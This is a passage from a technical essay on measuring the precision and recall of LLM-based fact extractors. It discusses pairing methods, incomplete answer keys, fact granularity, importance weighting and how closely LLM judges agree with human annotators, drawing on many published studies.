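The rule for what counts as a match can matter even more. When Dwivedi and Soni switched from exact to fuzzy matching, F1 rose by 0.121 for GPT-4o-mini and by 0.109 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under fuzzy matching, the two models differed by only 0.005. Their fuzzy rule is lenient enough to accept "Fiji Natural Artesian Water" for "Fiji" because one string contains the other. F1 scores from two papers with different matching rules are therefore weak evidence of which extractor is better.

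### Pairing before judging

Triples have no field names, so something has to decide which key entry to compare each one with. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, solve this problem for questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items. Their models mostly answer from memory, but the scoring would work for extraction too:

1. A program splits the model's answer into items.
2. It measures the word overlap between every item in the answer and every item in the key.
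3. An assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap.
4. The judge sees one pair at a time and marks it correct or incorrect. Items in the answer that have no partner are incorrect automatically.

One question is which films won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. The key has *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. A model answered with *Wonderlus*, *Gaia*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Vaselinetjie*. The program pairs the three shared titles and the judge accepts them, so precision and recall are both 3/4. *Kanarie* is the missing fact, and the program finds it without using the judge.

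Comparing each of 20 triples with each of 27 key entries would take 540 questions. Pairing them first leaves at most 20, and fewer if code settles the identical pairs. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that scores from judging a whole list at once correlate poorly with human grades.

Pairing also stops one key entry from counting twice. The earlier extractor returned each of its 18 correct facts three times. With a key of 27 entries, a judge that only checked whether each triple appears in the key would accept all 54, giving a recall of 54/27 = 2. With one-to-one pairing, recall is 18/27 = 0.667. Precision drops to 18/54 = 0.33, which is harsh if the repeats do no harm, so it may be better for the code to remove them first.

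One-to-one pairing can also be too strict. If the extractor returns (the Curies, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) and the key has separate entries for Marie and Pierre, the triple can match only one of them, although it expresses both facts.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 3,313 pairings on ListQA by hand and found 3,303 correct. The judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.79. Accepting every pair with a word overlap of at least 0.5 gave 89.3% agreement, so for short names the judge adds only a few percentage points.

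I expect more pairing errors in technical text. In the example above, *Wonderlus* and *Kanarie* were both free, but the program didn't pair them because they have no word in common. The same would happen to "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for one drug, so the pair would never reach the judge. *SCRIBES* (2025) and *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* compare triples by characters instead of words, which helps with spelling variants and some abbreviations, but not much with synonyms.

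A judge can also do the pairing itself. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) has the judge extract facts from the response and from the reference answer, then match them one to one with no partial credit. In the worked example, the judge counts about 14 facts in the response, 12 in the reference and 5 matches, for a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.42. The paper gives all three counts as approximate, which is a weakness because any counting error affects the scores. It would be safer to number the facts, have the judge return pairs of numbers, and use code to count the pairs and check that no fact is matched twice.

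### Reference facts and their importance

Another way to avoid double credit is to check whether each entry in the key appears in the output. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) does this for long answers written by language models. The judge receives one reference fact and the numbered statements from the answer, decides whether the statements cover the fact, and lists the ones that do. Several statements can cover a fact together, and one statement can cover several facts, so the triple about "the Curies" would get credit for both entries. Repeats cannot raise recall because each reference fact counts once. For precision, the judge separately checks every statement against retrieved documents.

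A model, not a person, extracts the reference facts from those documents, but the method would work the same way with a human answer key.

Jafari and colleagues also weight recall by importance. A model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With equal weight on the two ratings,

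importance = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

and weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts. Here is an example with invented ratings, for a short biography of Marie Curie:

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | yes |
| She was born in Warsaw | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | yes |
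| She studied in Paris | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | no |
| Becquerel shared the prize | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | no |

Ordinary recall is 2/4 = 0.50, and weighted recall is 3.50/5.25 = 0.67. If the biography had covered only the last two facts, weighted recall would be 0.33. A fact rated 1 on both scales has zero weight, so leaving it out doesn't lower weighted recall.

In the paper's tests, models covered a few highly important facts better than the full set. But a model rated the facts' importance, and the paper does not compare its ratings with human ones. People who write an answer key can avoid relying on a model's ratings by setting the weights in advance. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from scientific papers, calculates a separate F1 for each type of fact. Measurements make up 50% of the overall score, process conditions 20%, and materials and microstructures 15% each.

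Bayer's results show why weights can be useful. Mean precision over the 44 fields was 96.2%, but precision for the method of anaesthesia was only 32.5%. Anaesthesia can substantially change the laboratory values that researchers want to compare between studies, so this field matters far more to them than an equal weight of 1/44 would reflect.

### Facts that the key leaves out

The main objection to answer keys is that they are incomplete, so an extractor loses points for correct facts that the annotators left out. *Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about language models in particular. Annotators usually work from a fixed schema, while a language model may return true facts outside it. In one example, a model extracts (Tung Chee-hwa, nationality, Chinese), which is plausible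 but not in the key.

Some keys are incomplete because of how people made them. *Revisiting DocRED* (2022) describes this problem in DocRED, a benchmark for extracting relations from whole documents. The annotators mainly filtered triples that came from the Wikidata knowledge base or a trained model, so a fact found in neither source was unlikely to enter the key.

Fan and colleagues propose a remedy modelled on exam marking, where a teacher can give credit for a reasonable answer that is not on the marking sheet. One model pairs extracted facts with key entries. A second model compares each unmatched fact with the source text and gives it partial credit if the text seems to support it. On relation extraction, the score of LLaMA-2-Chat rose from 4.1 to 42.3, while that of a program trained for the task rose from 86.7 to 89.4, so the gap shrank from 83 points to 47. Some of this change comes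 from more flexible matching and some from crediting the extra facts, and the paper does not report the two effects separately. In a manual check of 200 facts that passed the second model's threshold, 80% were correct, so some of the extra credit was undeserved.

*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Re-DocRED, a relabelled version of DocRED, and had two language models review samples of the extracted facts that the key counted as wrong. The judges estimated that the document supported 20.5% of these facts for the extractor Qwen3.5-27B and 15.8% for GPT-4.1. Accepting the supported facts would raise precision from 0.421 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.307 to 0.42 for GPT-4.1. Even after this large correction, Qwen would still have the higher precision, and about half of the extracted facts would still be wrong.

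Roughly another fifth of the supposed errors were mismatches of convention. For example, GPT-4.1 often used a general "location" relation where the key has a relation for administrative territories. Some of these mismatches are real errors under Wikidata's definitions, so not all of them are faults in the key. All these estimates are uncertain because no person checked the judges' verdicts, and the judges agreed only moderately about relations (kappa 0.45 for Qwen's facts and 0.39 for GPT-4.1's).

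An answer key can also contain values that are missing from the source document. Bayer's experts used internal company records to fill some gaps in the reports. The extractor could not have found those values, and Vieira-Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that this makes perfect agreement impossible in some cases.

When a key is incomplete, evaluators usually let the judge consult the source as well. The judge first compares the extraction with the key, then checks only the unmatched facts against the source. Suppose the extractor returns 20 facts and 12 match the key. If the judge finds support in the source for 5 of the other 8, precision rises from 12/20 = 0.60 to 17/20 = 0.85.

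It is less obvious what to do with recall:

| Treatment of the 5 extra facts | Recall |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Add them to the matches only | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Add them to the matches and the key | 17/25 = 0.68 |

Adding the confirmed extra facts only to the matches lets them make up for missing ones, and recall could exceed 1. The formula Fan and colleagues print has this problem unless the facts are also added to the key. Adding them to both the matches and the key is more consistent, but it extends the key only with facts that this extractor found. Facts that both the extractor and the annotators missed still don't count. The simplest choice is to leave recall at 0.60 and describe it as recall against the key. When comparing several extractors, a developer can add the confirmed facts from all of them to the key and then grade every extractor again.

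However, a triple that the source supports must also fit the task to earn credit. A report may support a triple about the study director's job title, but that triple is no use if the task was to extract only the director's name. The judge therefore needs the rules the annotators followed as well as the source.

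## Who decides what counts as a fact that should have been extracted?

The annotators' rules determine how many facts a source contains, so recall has no fixed value until someone writes the rules. The rules have to specify how finely to divide the text, which kinds of fact are in scope, and how much a minor omission matters. Without written rules, the judge makes these choices and may make them differently for each document.

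### The size of a fact

Suppose an extractor returns 10 correct triples, and the judge describes the missing facts in two sentences, each holding enough information for four triples. If a program counts each sentence as one missing fact, recall is 10/12 = 0.83. If it counts triples, recall is 10/18 = 0.56. The first figure mixes units because it counts correct facts as triples and missing facts as sentences. Asking the judge to write each missing fact as a triple prevents this, but two careful people can still divide the same sentence into different numbers of triples.

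*BenchIEFL* (Lamarche and Langlais, 2024) re-annotates BenchIE, an answer key for extractors that may use any relation, not just those on a fixed list. The original key has 1,354 facts for 300 sentences, and the new one has 1,798. An extractor that matched 1,000 facts in each would have a recall of 0.74 against the original key and 0.56 against the new one.

The new key is longer partly because it includes more implied facts and partly because its triples have to be as small as possible. "The group was created in 2020 by three people" becomes three facts: the group was created, it was created in 2020, and it was created by three people. The first adds nothing to the other two, but an extractor that omits it loses a third of its recall on that sentence. Facts are not split if that would make them untrue. "The dog is black and brown" stays whole because the dog is not a black dog or a brown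 dog.

Very small facts can also lose their meaning. One sentence in BenchIE describes what happens when two hydrophobic particles come very close. The original key includes a triple stating that the particles come very close, which Lamarche and Langlais mark as false because it drops the "when". *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, concludes that neither the smallest nor the largest unit is ideal, and that a fact cut down too far no longer makes sense on its own.

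A judge needs a rule for cases where the extraction and the answer key divide the text into facts differently. *GRID* (2026), which describes a system for building knowledge graphs from security reports, lets several extracted facts together count as one key fact if the text supports them and the subject stays the same. In the opposite case, Lamarche and Langlais accept an extracted triple that combines two key facts but reject one that combines three or more.

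These choices can change which extractor looks best. Lamarche and Langlais scored seven extractors on four benchmarks and got very different rankings. Scores on their own key correlated at 0.94 with results on a question-answering task, compared with 0.62 for BenchIE and −0.65 for CaRB, an older benchmark. But seven extractors is a small sample, and Lamarche and Langlais had rewritten the task's answers in the format of their key and used their own matching program. The results are better evidence that the benchmarks disagree than that theirs is right.

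### Implied, repeated and negated facts

Dividing a text into smaller pieces also tends to bring in facts that the text only implies. *ATOM* (2025), which builds graphs of dated facts, has a language model split the text into small statements before extraction. This raised recall by about 31% but lowered precision, partly because the model added plausible inferences that were not in the answer key. Whether those inferences count as errors depends on the key's rule about implied facts.

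In a sample of sentences, 34% of the facts in the new BenchIE key were inferred, compared with 2.5% in the original. Lamarche and Langlais include an inference if it follows directly from the sentence. They infer that Beck is Jewish from "Jason Charles Beck, a Jewish Canadian musician", but not that Gonzales is Jewish from "Gonzales is the son of Ashkenazi Jews", because the second inference requires outside knowledge about heredity.

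*WiRe57* (2018), an earlier benchmark, leaves out anything the text only suggests. It cites a rule that an extractor should return (John, managed to open, the door) but doesn't have to return (John, opened, the door). Friedrich, Gashteovski and colleagues (2021), in *AnnIE*, define a fact as the group of all its acceptable wordings. If the answer key puts both of these triples in one group, an extractor gets credit once for returning either or both.

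Inverse relations need a counting rule too, and *Revisiting DocRED* notes that DocRED has many of them. If (Pierre Curie, married, Marie Curie) counts separately from (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie), the Curie passage has seven facts instead of six, and the extractor's recall falls from 0.67 to 0.57.

A source may state the same fact several times. For a database, it should normally count once, although two blood pressure readings taken an hour apart are two facts. Repetition is harder to handle when a fact's location matters. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited the notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from medical consultations. A panel of models reviewed each suspected error and rejected most of the suspected omissions. Of 40 rejections that the researchers sampled, 10 were made because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some published schemes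 would still count such a fact as missing, because they require each fact to be in a particular section.

Negated facts are easy to lose in a triple, which has no separate place for "not". But they can be essential, for example when a doctor treats chest pain as muscular because the patient reports no heart symptoms. A guideline can require the extractor to record negated facts that the source states, but not every possible one, because there is no limit to what a patient does not have.

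Retractions and attributed claims cause similar problems. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed the plan to an arm brace, but a scribe recorded that the splint had been applied. Lamarche and Langlais use the sentence "The earth is flat, according to an Apple Valley man" to show why a triple should keep the attribution, since without it the triple would read as a claim that the earth is flat.

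### The judging rules in Agents-K1

Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-K1*, wrote many of these choices into their instructions for the judge. Their system turns scientific papers into knowledge graphs. DeepSeek-V3 graded its extractions from 100 papers in each of six fields, counting wrong and missing items with the same formulas as *AutoSchemaKG*. The rules differed between five kinds of information:

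| Information | Rule for the judge | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as authors | Check every name and affiliation | 74.48 (physics) | 87.81 (computer science) |
| Methods, tasks and datasets | Accept synonyms; ignore missing trivial details | 68.36 (physics) | 82.00 (computer science) |
| Contributions and findings | Accept summaries; ignore missing minor findings | 84.92 (biology) | 93.51 (chemistry) |
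| Citations | Reject invented references; check the reason for citing | 75.04 (physics) | 85.33 (earth science) |
| Relations between entities | Accept lasting knowledge only; penalise numerical results | 68.02 (physics) | 86.69 (computer science) |

F1, averaged over the five kinds, ranged from 79.07 in physics to 87.11 in computer science.

Accepting synonyms corrects a fault of exact matching, since "ConvNet" and "convolutional neural network" mean the same thing. But ignoring minor omissions removes items from the missing list, so recall rises by definition even though the extraction hasn't changed.

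The resulting figure can be higher than both recall on the important facts and recall on all facts. Suppose an extractor returns 10 important facts and 8 minor ones, all correct, and misses 3 important facts and 6 minor ones.

| Facts counted | Recall |
|---|---|
| All facts | 18/27 = 0.67 |
| Important facts only | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| All correct facts, but only important omissions | 18/21 = 0.86 |

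The last row follows the formula in *Agents-K1*, which counts every correct item but defines missing items as "critical information omitted from the source text". Minor facts therefore raise the score when the extractor finds them but don't lower it when the extractor misses them. The effect is smaller for relations, where the judge penalises trivial items such as numerical results. The scope rule also affects precision for relations, because extracting a number can count as an error even when the paper states it.

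Contributions and findings had the highest recall and F1 in all six fields. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that the system captures the essence of a paper, but this category also has some of the most lenient grading rules. If a paper reports a 5% gain in accuracy, the judge accepts "Performance Improvement" as a correct extraction, and it lowers recall only if the central contribution or main conclusion is absent. Grading the same extractions under stricter rules would help to show whether the lenient rules explain the high scores, but Cao and colleagues report results for only one set of rules.

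### Reference notes written by clinicians

One way to avoid writing such rules is to let experts decide, by using documents they have already written as the answer key. Researchers often grade AI-written medical notes this way, against a clinician's note on the same consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 of these reference notes against their transcripts in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study that mainly tests whether judges notice omissions. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient's case. The average was 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one.

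The researchers put little weight on the figure of 100%, because a single model did the checking under a strict standard and the British notes are deliberately brief. Just over half of all the discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts, and a doctor may have left some of them out because the next reader would not need them. About a sixth were outright errors, which a doctor's choice of what to include cannot justify. The audit shows that a clinician's note is a poor list of the facts in a consultation, but not that all 98 notes were bad.

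Fox and colleagues made their own lists of the facts each note should contain. Lists written by people averaged 24.1 required facts per consultation, while lists extracted by a model averaged 42.4. A note with 20 of the required facts would have a recall of 0.83 against a list of 24.1 facts and 0.47 against a list of 42.4. Where both kinds of list existed for a consultation, the model had found 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed, so the extra length came mostly from additional facts.

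They then kept only the facts without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient. This reduced the model's lists to an average of 24.8 to 32.6 facts, depending on where the consultations came from. The model also found 13 such facts that were missing from the lists written by people, many of them denials or advice about when to seek further help.

### Grading importance

Deciding which omissions are serious also takes judgement, and models judge inconsistently without written criteria. Fox and colleagues asked two successive generations of one model family to grade the importance of 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models agreed on 66% of the details, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.177. Of the 52 details one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

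The researchers wrote a rubric that grades each detail as critical, supporting or peripheral. A detail is critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change what a clinician does or create a safety risk. It is supporting if the error would only weaken the record, and peripheral otherwise. When in doubt, the grader chooses the lower grade. Two models from different families applied the rubric to 683 details and agreed with a kappa of 0.662.

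Fox and colleagues caution that the pair of models and the set of details changed between the two runs, as well as the rubric. But kappa with the rubric was still between 0.50 and 0.56 under the first run's harder design, so the rubric probably explains much of the improvement.

Agreement does not make the grades correct. On one set of details, the rubric raised the share that a model family graded as critical from 51% to 64%, which would change any recall figure based on critical facts alone. Grades from two clinicians do give the models' grades some support. The clinicians used the rubric to grade 32 errors between them, and 25 of their grades matched the models' exactly, while the other seven were one grade apart.

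How serious an error must be before it counts can greatly change the total. In the audit of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues gave one model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice and changed only the instruction. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

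These figures cover every kind of error, but importance and scope matter especially for omissions. Of the 40 rejected omissions sampled, 26 were rejected because the fact was unimportant or did not belong in that kind of note.

### Every stated fact, or only what the user needs?

Counting every stated fact makes sense for a general database, because its builders cannot know which facts someone will look up later. This also makes it harder to improve a score by declaring the missing facts unimportant. But a footnote can then count as much as a drug dose, and an extractor that found every useful fact gets a low recall when the list of expected facts includes many trivial ones.

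Even an answer key meant to be complete may reflect an unintended selection of facts. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, relabelled part of DocRED from scratch. They found that the original key favoured popular entities and relations, so what counted as a fact had depended partly on the programs that suggested facts to the annotators.

Counting only the facts a user needs gives a more useful number, if someone can define the need. Since 2003, question-answering evaluations at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, have separated "vital" facts, which a good answer must contain, from "okay" facts, which are good to have. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated this with GPT-4o. Their prompt limits the list to 30 facts, so for a long document the limit may determine the denominator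 of recall. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes combining importance ratings from several assessors to rely less on one person's opinion.

A model's output is a poor guide to what users need. Jafari and colleagues criticise an earlier method for setting the required number of facts to the median number that a group of models produced. They argue that the right number depends on the question and how much detail the user wants.

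For an extractor with a known purpose, the main score should be recall on the facts that purpose requires, reported alongside recall on all facts in scope. Reporting both requires an importance label on every fact, including those the extractor found. In the earlier example, the two scores would be 10/13 and 18/27. The criteria should be fixed before anyone sees the extraction, so that nobody can adjust them to improve the result.

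The judge prompt given earlier has a place for scope rules. For animal study reports, they might read:

```
UNIT: One relation per fact. Do not split a fact if the parts
  would be untrue or unclear on their own.
IN SCOPE: Diet, fasting, anaesthesia and blood collection.
OUT OF SCOPE: Staff, equipment, and results of other studies.
IMPLIED FACTS: Include only what must be true if the sentence
  is true. Do not use outside knowledge.
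REPEATS: Count a fact once, wherever it appears. Measurements
  at different times are different facts. Do not count the
  inverse of a fact separately.
NEGATION: Include stated denials, such as "no fasting", and
  keep the negation in the relation.
UNCERTAINTY: Keep words such as "probably" or "according to".
  If the report corrects itself, use the final version.
IMPORTANCE: "core" if a researcher could draw a wrong
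  conclusion without the fact, otherwise "minor". If in doubt,
  choose "minor".
```

People can still apply written rules differently. Lamarche and Langlais had two experienced researchers check a sample of sentences from both BenchIE keys against the new guidelines. They agreed only moderately on which sentences broke them (kappas of 0.62 to 0.68). So before grading an extractor, it is worth having two people apply the rules separately to a few documents and adding an example to the rules wherever their counts differ.

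## How closely do judges agree with human annotators?

A judge and a person can agree about whether a single fact is correct, about how many facts in a document are correct, or about which of two extractors is better. A judge that does well on one of these can do badly on another, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which one it measures.

### Counting the relations in a text

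Laskar and colleagues tested counting directly on three biomedical collections. One covers chemicals and the diseases they cause (500 texts), another covers drugs and their targets in the body (1,159 texts), and the third covers drugs that interact with each other (191 texts). Eight judges each received the text, the answer key and the extractor's output. Each returned the number of correct relations and the total number of relations in the output, which are enough to calculate precision. A judgement counted as correct only if both numbers matched the human ones.

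The first outputs came from four older models that answered in free text. GPT-4o-mini was the best judge on every collection. It matched both human counts for 48% of the chemical-disease outputs, 53% of the drug-target outputs and 59% of the drug-drug outputs. None of the other seven judges reached 50% on any collection.

Some of the judge's errors came from splitting the output into relations differently from the annotators, before it compared anything with the key. One extractor had listed two compounds and six side effects, which makes 12 relations, and the annotators accepted 8 of them. GPT-4o-mini counted 6 relations and accepted 5, so it put precision at 0.83 instead of 0.67. In another output, the judge apparently read "Thiopentone and propofol" as one drug. It counted one relation and rejected it, whereas the annotators counted two and accepted one.

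Laskar and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo extract the relations twice, once as free text and once as JSON, with a separate entry for each relation. The table's last column is calculated from their results for all eight judges.

| Relations | Best judge on free text | Best judge on JSON | Average gain over eight judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-disease | 48.4% | 70.2% | 23 points |
| Drug-drug | 47.1% | 53.9% | 4 points |
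| Drug-target | 66.4% | 72.4% | 4 points |

JSON output removes most of the splitting problem, which helped a lot for chemicals and diseases. The gains were smaller elsewhere, perhaps because drug-drug and drug-target relations have a third part, the type of interaction, and a judge still has to compare "inhibitor" with "antagonist" even when the output is JSON. JSON also lets a program, rather than the judge, count the total.

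Training the judge on human judgements also helped, even when those judgements came from a different collection. After training on the 500 chemical-disease outputs, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 61.8% to 75.8% on drug-target relations, and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini rose from 36.9% to 69.5%. Training on drug-target outputs and testing on chemical-disease ones gave smaller gains of 3.6 and 11 points. In both directions, the trained Qwen scored higher than every untrained judge, including the commercial ones.

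All of these judges had the answer key. In one further test, Laskar and colleagues had GPT-4o count chemical-disease relations without it. They measured the root mean squared error, which is the typical distance between the judge's counts and the human ones, with large errors weighing more. The error was 1.53 relations on JSON output and 3.19 on free text. With the key, seven of the eight cheaper judges had errors below 1.53 on the same JSON output, which suggests that having the key mattered more than using the stronger model. The comparison is imperfect because Laskar and colleagues did not also test GPT-4o with the key. The annotators also used the key for their own counts, so a judge without it is counted as wrong when it accepts a true relation that the key leaves out.

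Judges may now be able to do better than these results suggest. To keep costs down, Laskar and colleagues chose the cheapest commercial models of 2024 and open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the newest of them from early 2025. Their scoring is also strict, since a judge that is off by one relation gets no more credit than one that is off by ten. They don't report how often their two annotators produced the same counts before discussing their differences, so it is unclear how far below a person's score 70% is.

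### A stronger model on whole sentences

Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, tested a stronger judge on a similar all-or-nothing question. A program had labelled the people, places, organisations and dates in Luxembourgish sentences, and the judge had to keep a sentence only if every label was right and none was missing.

GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 405 of 500 sentences, or 81%, with a kappa of 0.62. Two native speakers agreed with each other on 414, with a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5-mini gave exactly the same verdicts as GPT-5 at about a seventh of the cost. Some other models were useless as judges. Gemma-3-27B-IT agreed with the human verdict on only 177 sentences, partly because it rejected sentences that rightly had no labels. Its kappa was −0.29, which is worse than chance.

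GPT-5's 405 and the speakers' 414 measure different kinds of agreement, so their closeness doesn't show that GPT-5 is almost as good as a person. GPT-5 agreed on 405 sentences with the consensus that the speakers reached after discussion, while the speakers agreed with each other on 414 before it. Because every verdict is yes or no, the consensus must have matched one speaker's verdict in each of their 86 disagreements. A speaker therefore matched the consensus on 457 sentences on average, or 91%, ten points more than GPT-5. That comparison favors the speakers too much, because they helped to write the consensus. The fairest test would compare GPT-5 with each speaker's original verdicts.

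### Verdicts on single facts

Several studies from 2026 report good agreement when the judge considers one item at a time. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds triples whose evidence is spread over several passages. For example, one passage of a novel may describe a swamp and another a fight, and only a reader of both can tell that the fight took place in the swamp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether each new triple was correct and whether the cited passages supported it. The researchers labelled 100 triples themselves, and the kappa between their labels and the model's was 0.765 for correctness and 0.781 for citation support.

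These are good results for difficult triples, but 100 is a small sample. By the standard-error formula used earlier, the true kappa for correctness could be anywhere from about 0.6 to above 0.9. Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.94 between the judge's verdicts and their own, but a judge that accepted every triple might score nearly as high. DeepSeek accepted 84% of the triples in the full set, and if 84% of the sample was correct, accepting everything would give an F1 of about 0.92.

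*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) evaluated bibliography entries written by language models, checking fields such as author, year and page numbers. Code first standardized capitals, accents and journal abbreviations, then compared each field with the correct record, which settled 93.6% of the fields. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, classified the rest as partially correct, taken from a different paper or made up.

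On a sample of 521 such fields, the judge and a human annotator chose the same label 80.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Agreement was lower than in the previous study, but the judge saw only the fields that code could not settle. If the code's labels were all correct, agreement over all fields would be about 98.7%. The judge also had to name the kind of error, which is harder than choosing between right and wrong.

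Two unclear rules caused 66 of the 102 disagreements. When a model gave the wrong type of entry, such as "misc" for a journal article, the judge usually marked it as made up, while the annotator followed a guideline that related types were partially correct. The judge and the annotator agreed on only 2 of the 39 entry types in the sample. When a model gave the identifier of a preprint instead of the published paper, the judge tended to treat the preprint as a different paper, while the annotator treated it as another version of the same one. Kappa was 0.84 when entry types and identifiers were excluded.

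The judge was also stricter overall. It labelled 60 fields as made up or taken from another paper when the annotator considered them partially correct. It labelled only 13 fields as partially correct when the annotator considered them made up or taken from another paper.

A developer can correct this kind of disagreement by adding a rule to the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-Judge Meets LLM-as-Optimizer* automates this step with a second model that revises the prompt of a judge for data extracted from organic chemistry procedures. The researchers looked for the settings that best matched expert chemists on more than 800 annotated reaction steps. The abstract reports "good agreement" but gives no number. Agreement on the steps that guided the revisions would be too optimistic, so a revised prompt needs testing on steps that the second model has not used.

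Two further studies give similar figures for single items. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80 on three tasks that turn test documents for Ethernet switches into a graph. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which tests how systems gather evidence from the works of one author, an annotator agreed with 91.2% and 88.4% of the judge's verdicts on two sets of 1,000 pieces of evidence. The annotator was reviewing the judge's existing verdicts, which can make agreement look higher than it would with blind labelling.

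*AuthTrace* also shows agreement falling when the judge has to give a grade. The same judge scored whole answers from 0 to 3, and most of its disagreements with the annotator were about whether a partly correct answer deserved a 1 or a 2. Even with the scale reduced to correct and incorrect, they agreed on only 82% of the answers.

### Why good verdicts can still give wrong totals

Suppose an extractor returns 20 triples from each document, 16 correct and 4 wrong. The judge accepts 95% of the correct triples and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, so 92% of its verdicts are right. If its errors are independent, it will get all 20 verdicts right in only 18% of documents (0.95¹⁶ × 0.80⁴). It will report the right number of correct triples in 36% of documents, because rejecting a correct triple and accepting a wrong one cancel out in the count.

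This judge would do poorly in a test like the one by Laskar and colleagues, though a developer might be quite satisfied with it. On average it accepts 15.2 of the 16 correct triples and 0.8 of the 4 wrong ones, for a total of 16 of the 20. Over many documents, the pooled precision would therefore be 0.80, which is the correct value.

That only works when the two kinds of error balance. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, shows what happens when they don't. Its judge compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones:

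| | Person: correct | Person: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Agreement is 88.3%, only slightly lower than in the invented example, and kappa is 0.74. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers, often because they were accurate but not specific enough, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. As a result, the judge rated 62% of the answers correct, while people rated 72% correct. Judging more answers would not reduce this difference.

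Real errors are often not independent either. A judge that gets a rule wrong will repeat the mistake in every document where the rule applies, as Gemini did with the types of bibliography entry. The direction of the errors is therefore more useful than the agreement rate to anyone using the counts. A study can report the direction by printing the four cells of the table above, and *Beyond Case Law* is unusual in doing so.

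The invented example also leaves out the splitting problem, because it assumes that everyone judges the same 20 triples. In the studies of single verdicts, the researchers had already divided the material into triples, fields or pieces of evidence. The judges that did worst in counting had to divide it themselves, and a judge that turns 12 relations into 6 has the wrong total even if all its verdicts are correct.

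### How well people agree with each other

Researchers often treat the level of agreement between humans as the upper limit for agreement between the judge and a human. If two experts agree on 88% of cases, it is unreasonable to expect a model to agree with either of them on 99%.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, measured how closely two experts agreed on a task similar to listing the facts in a source. The experts, who both had doctorates in tax law, read the same 20 Italian court judgments and listed the legal issues each court had decided. They had written the guidelines together and practised on 20 other judgments. Their lists agreed with an F1 of 88.1%.

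The first expert still listed 47 issues and the second only 37. All 37 were also on the first expert's list, so they disagreed only about the other 10. This was probably less because they understood the law differently than because they differed in how finely to divide a judgment or what to count as a separate issue. F1 was 97.1% when they listed the legal sources relevant to an issue both had accepted, a task that leaves less to decide.

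The extractor, DeepSeek-V3, listed 30 issues, and both experts accepted the same 28. The first expert's list had 47 issues and the second's had 37, so the extractor's recall was 28/47 = 0.60 by the first list and 28/37 = 0.76 by the second. It would be hard to show that a judge was wrong if its recall figure fell between those two.

People agreed far less in Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*. Crowd workers read short promotional summaries of hotels and marked any words that the hotel's description did not support. Two workers marked each summary, which gave two complete sets of annotations, and the researchers compared these with each other and with the errors that two models marked. These are the results for hotels with longer descriptions, counting any overlap between the marked words as a match:

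| | Errors marked | F1 with first human set | F1 with second human set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human set | 176 | | 0.34 |
| Second human set | 154 | 0.34 | |
| Gemma 3 | 85 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 258 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The two human sets contain similar numbers of errors but mostly different ones. The tax experts had nearly the same items but quite different totals. So similar totals are not evidence that two graders found the same errors.

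The models agreed with people even less than people agreed with each other. Schmidtová and colleagues also tested shorter descriptions and a stricter rule that required the same type of error. Across all these conditions, a model agreed with one set of human annotations more than the other human set did in only 2 of 16 comparisons.

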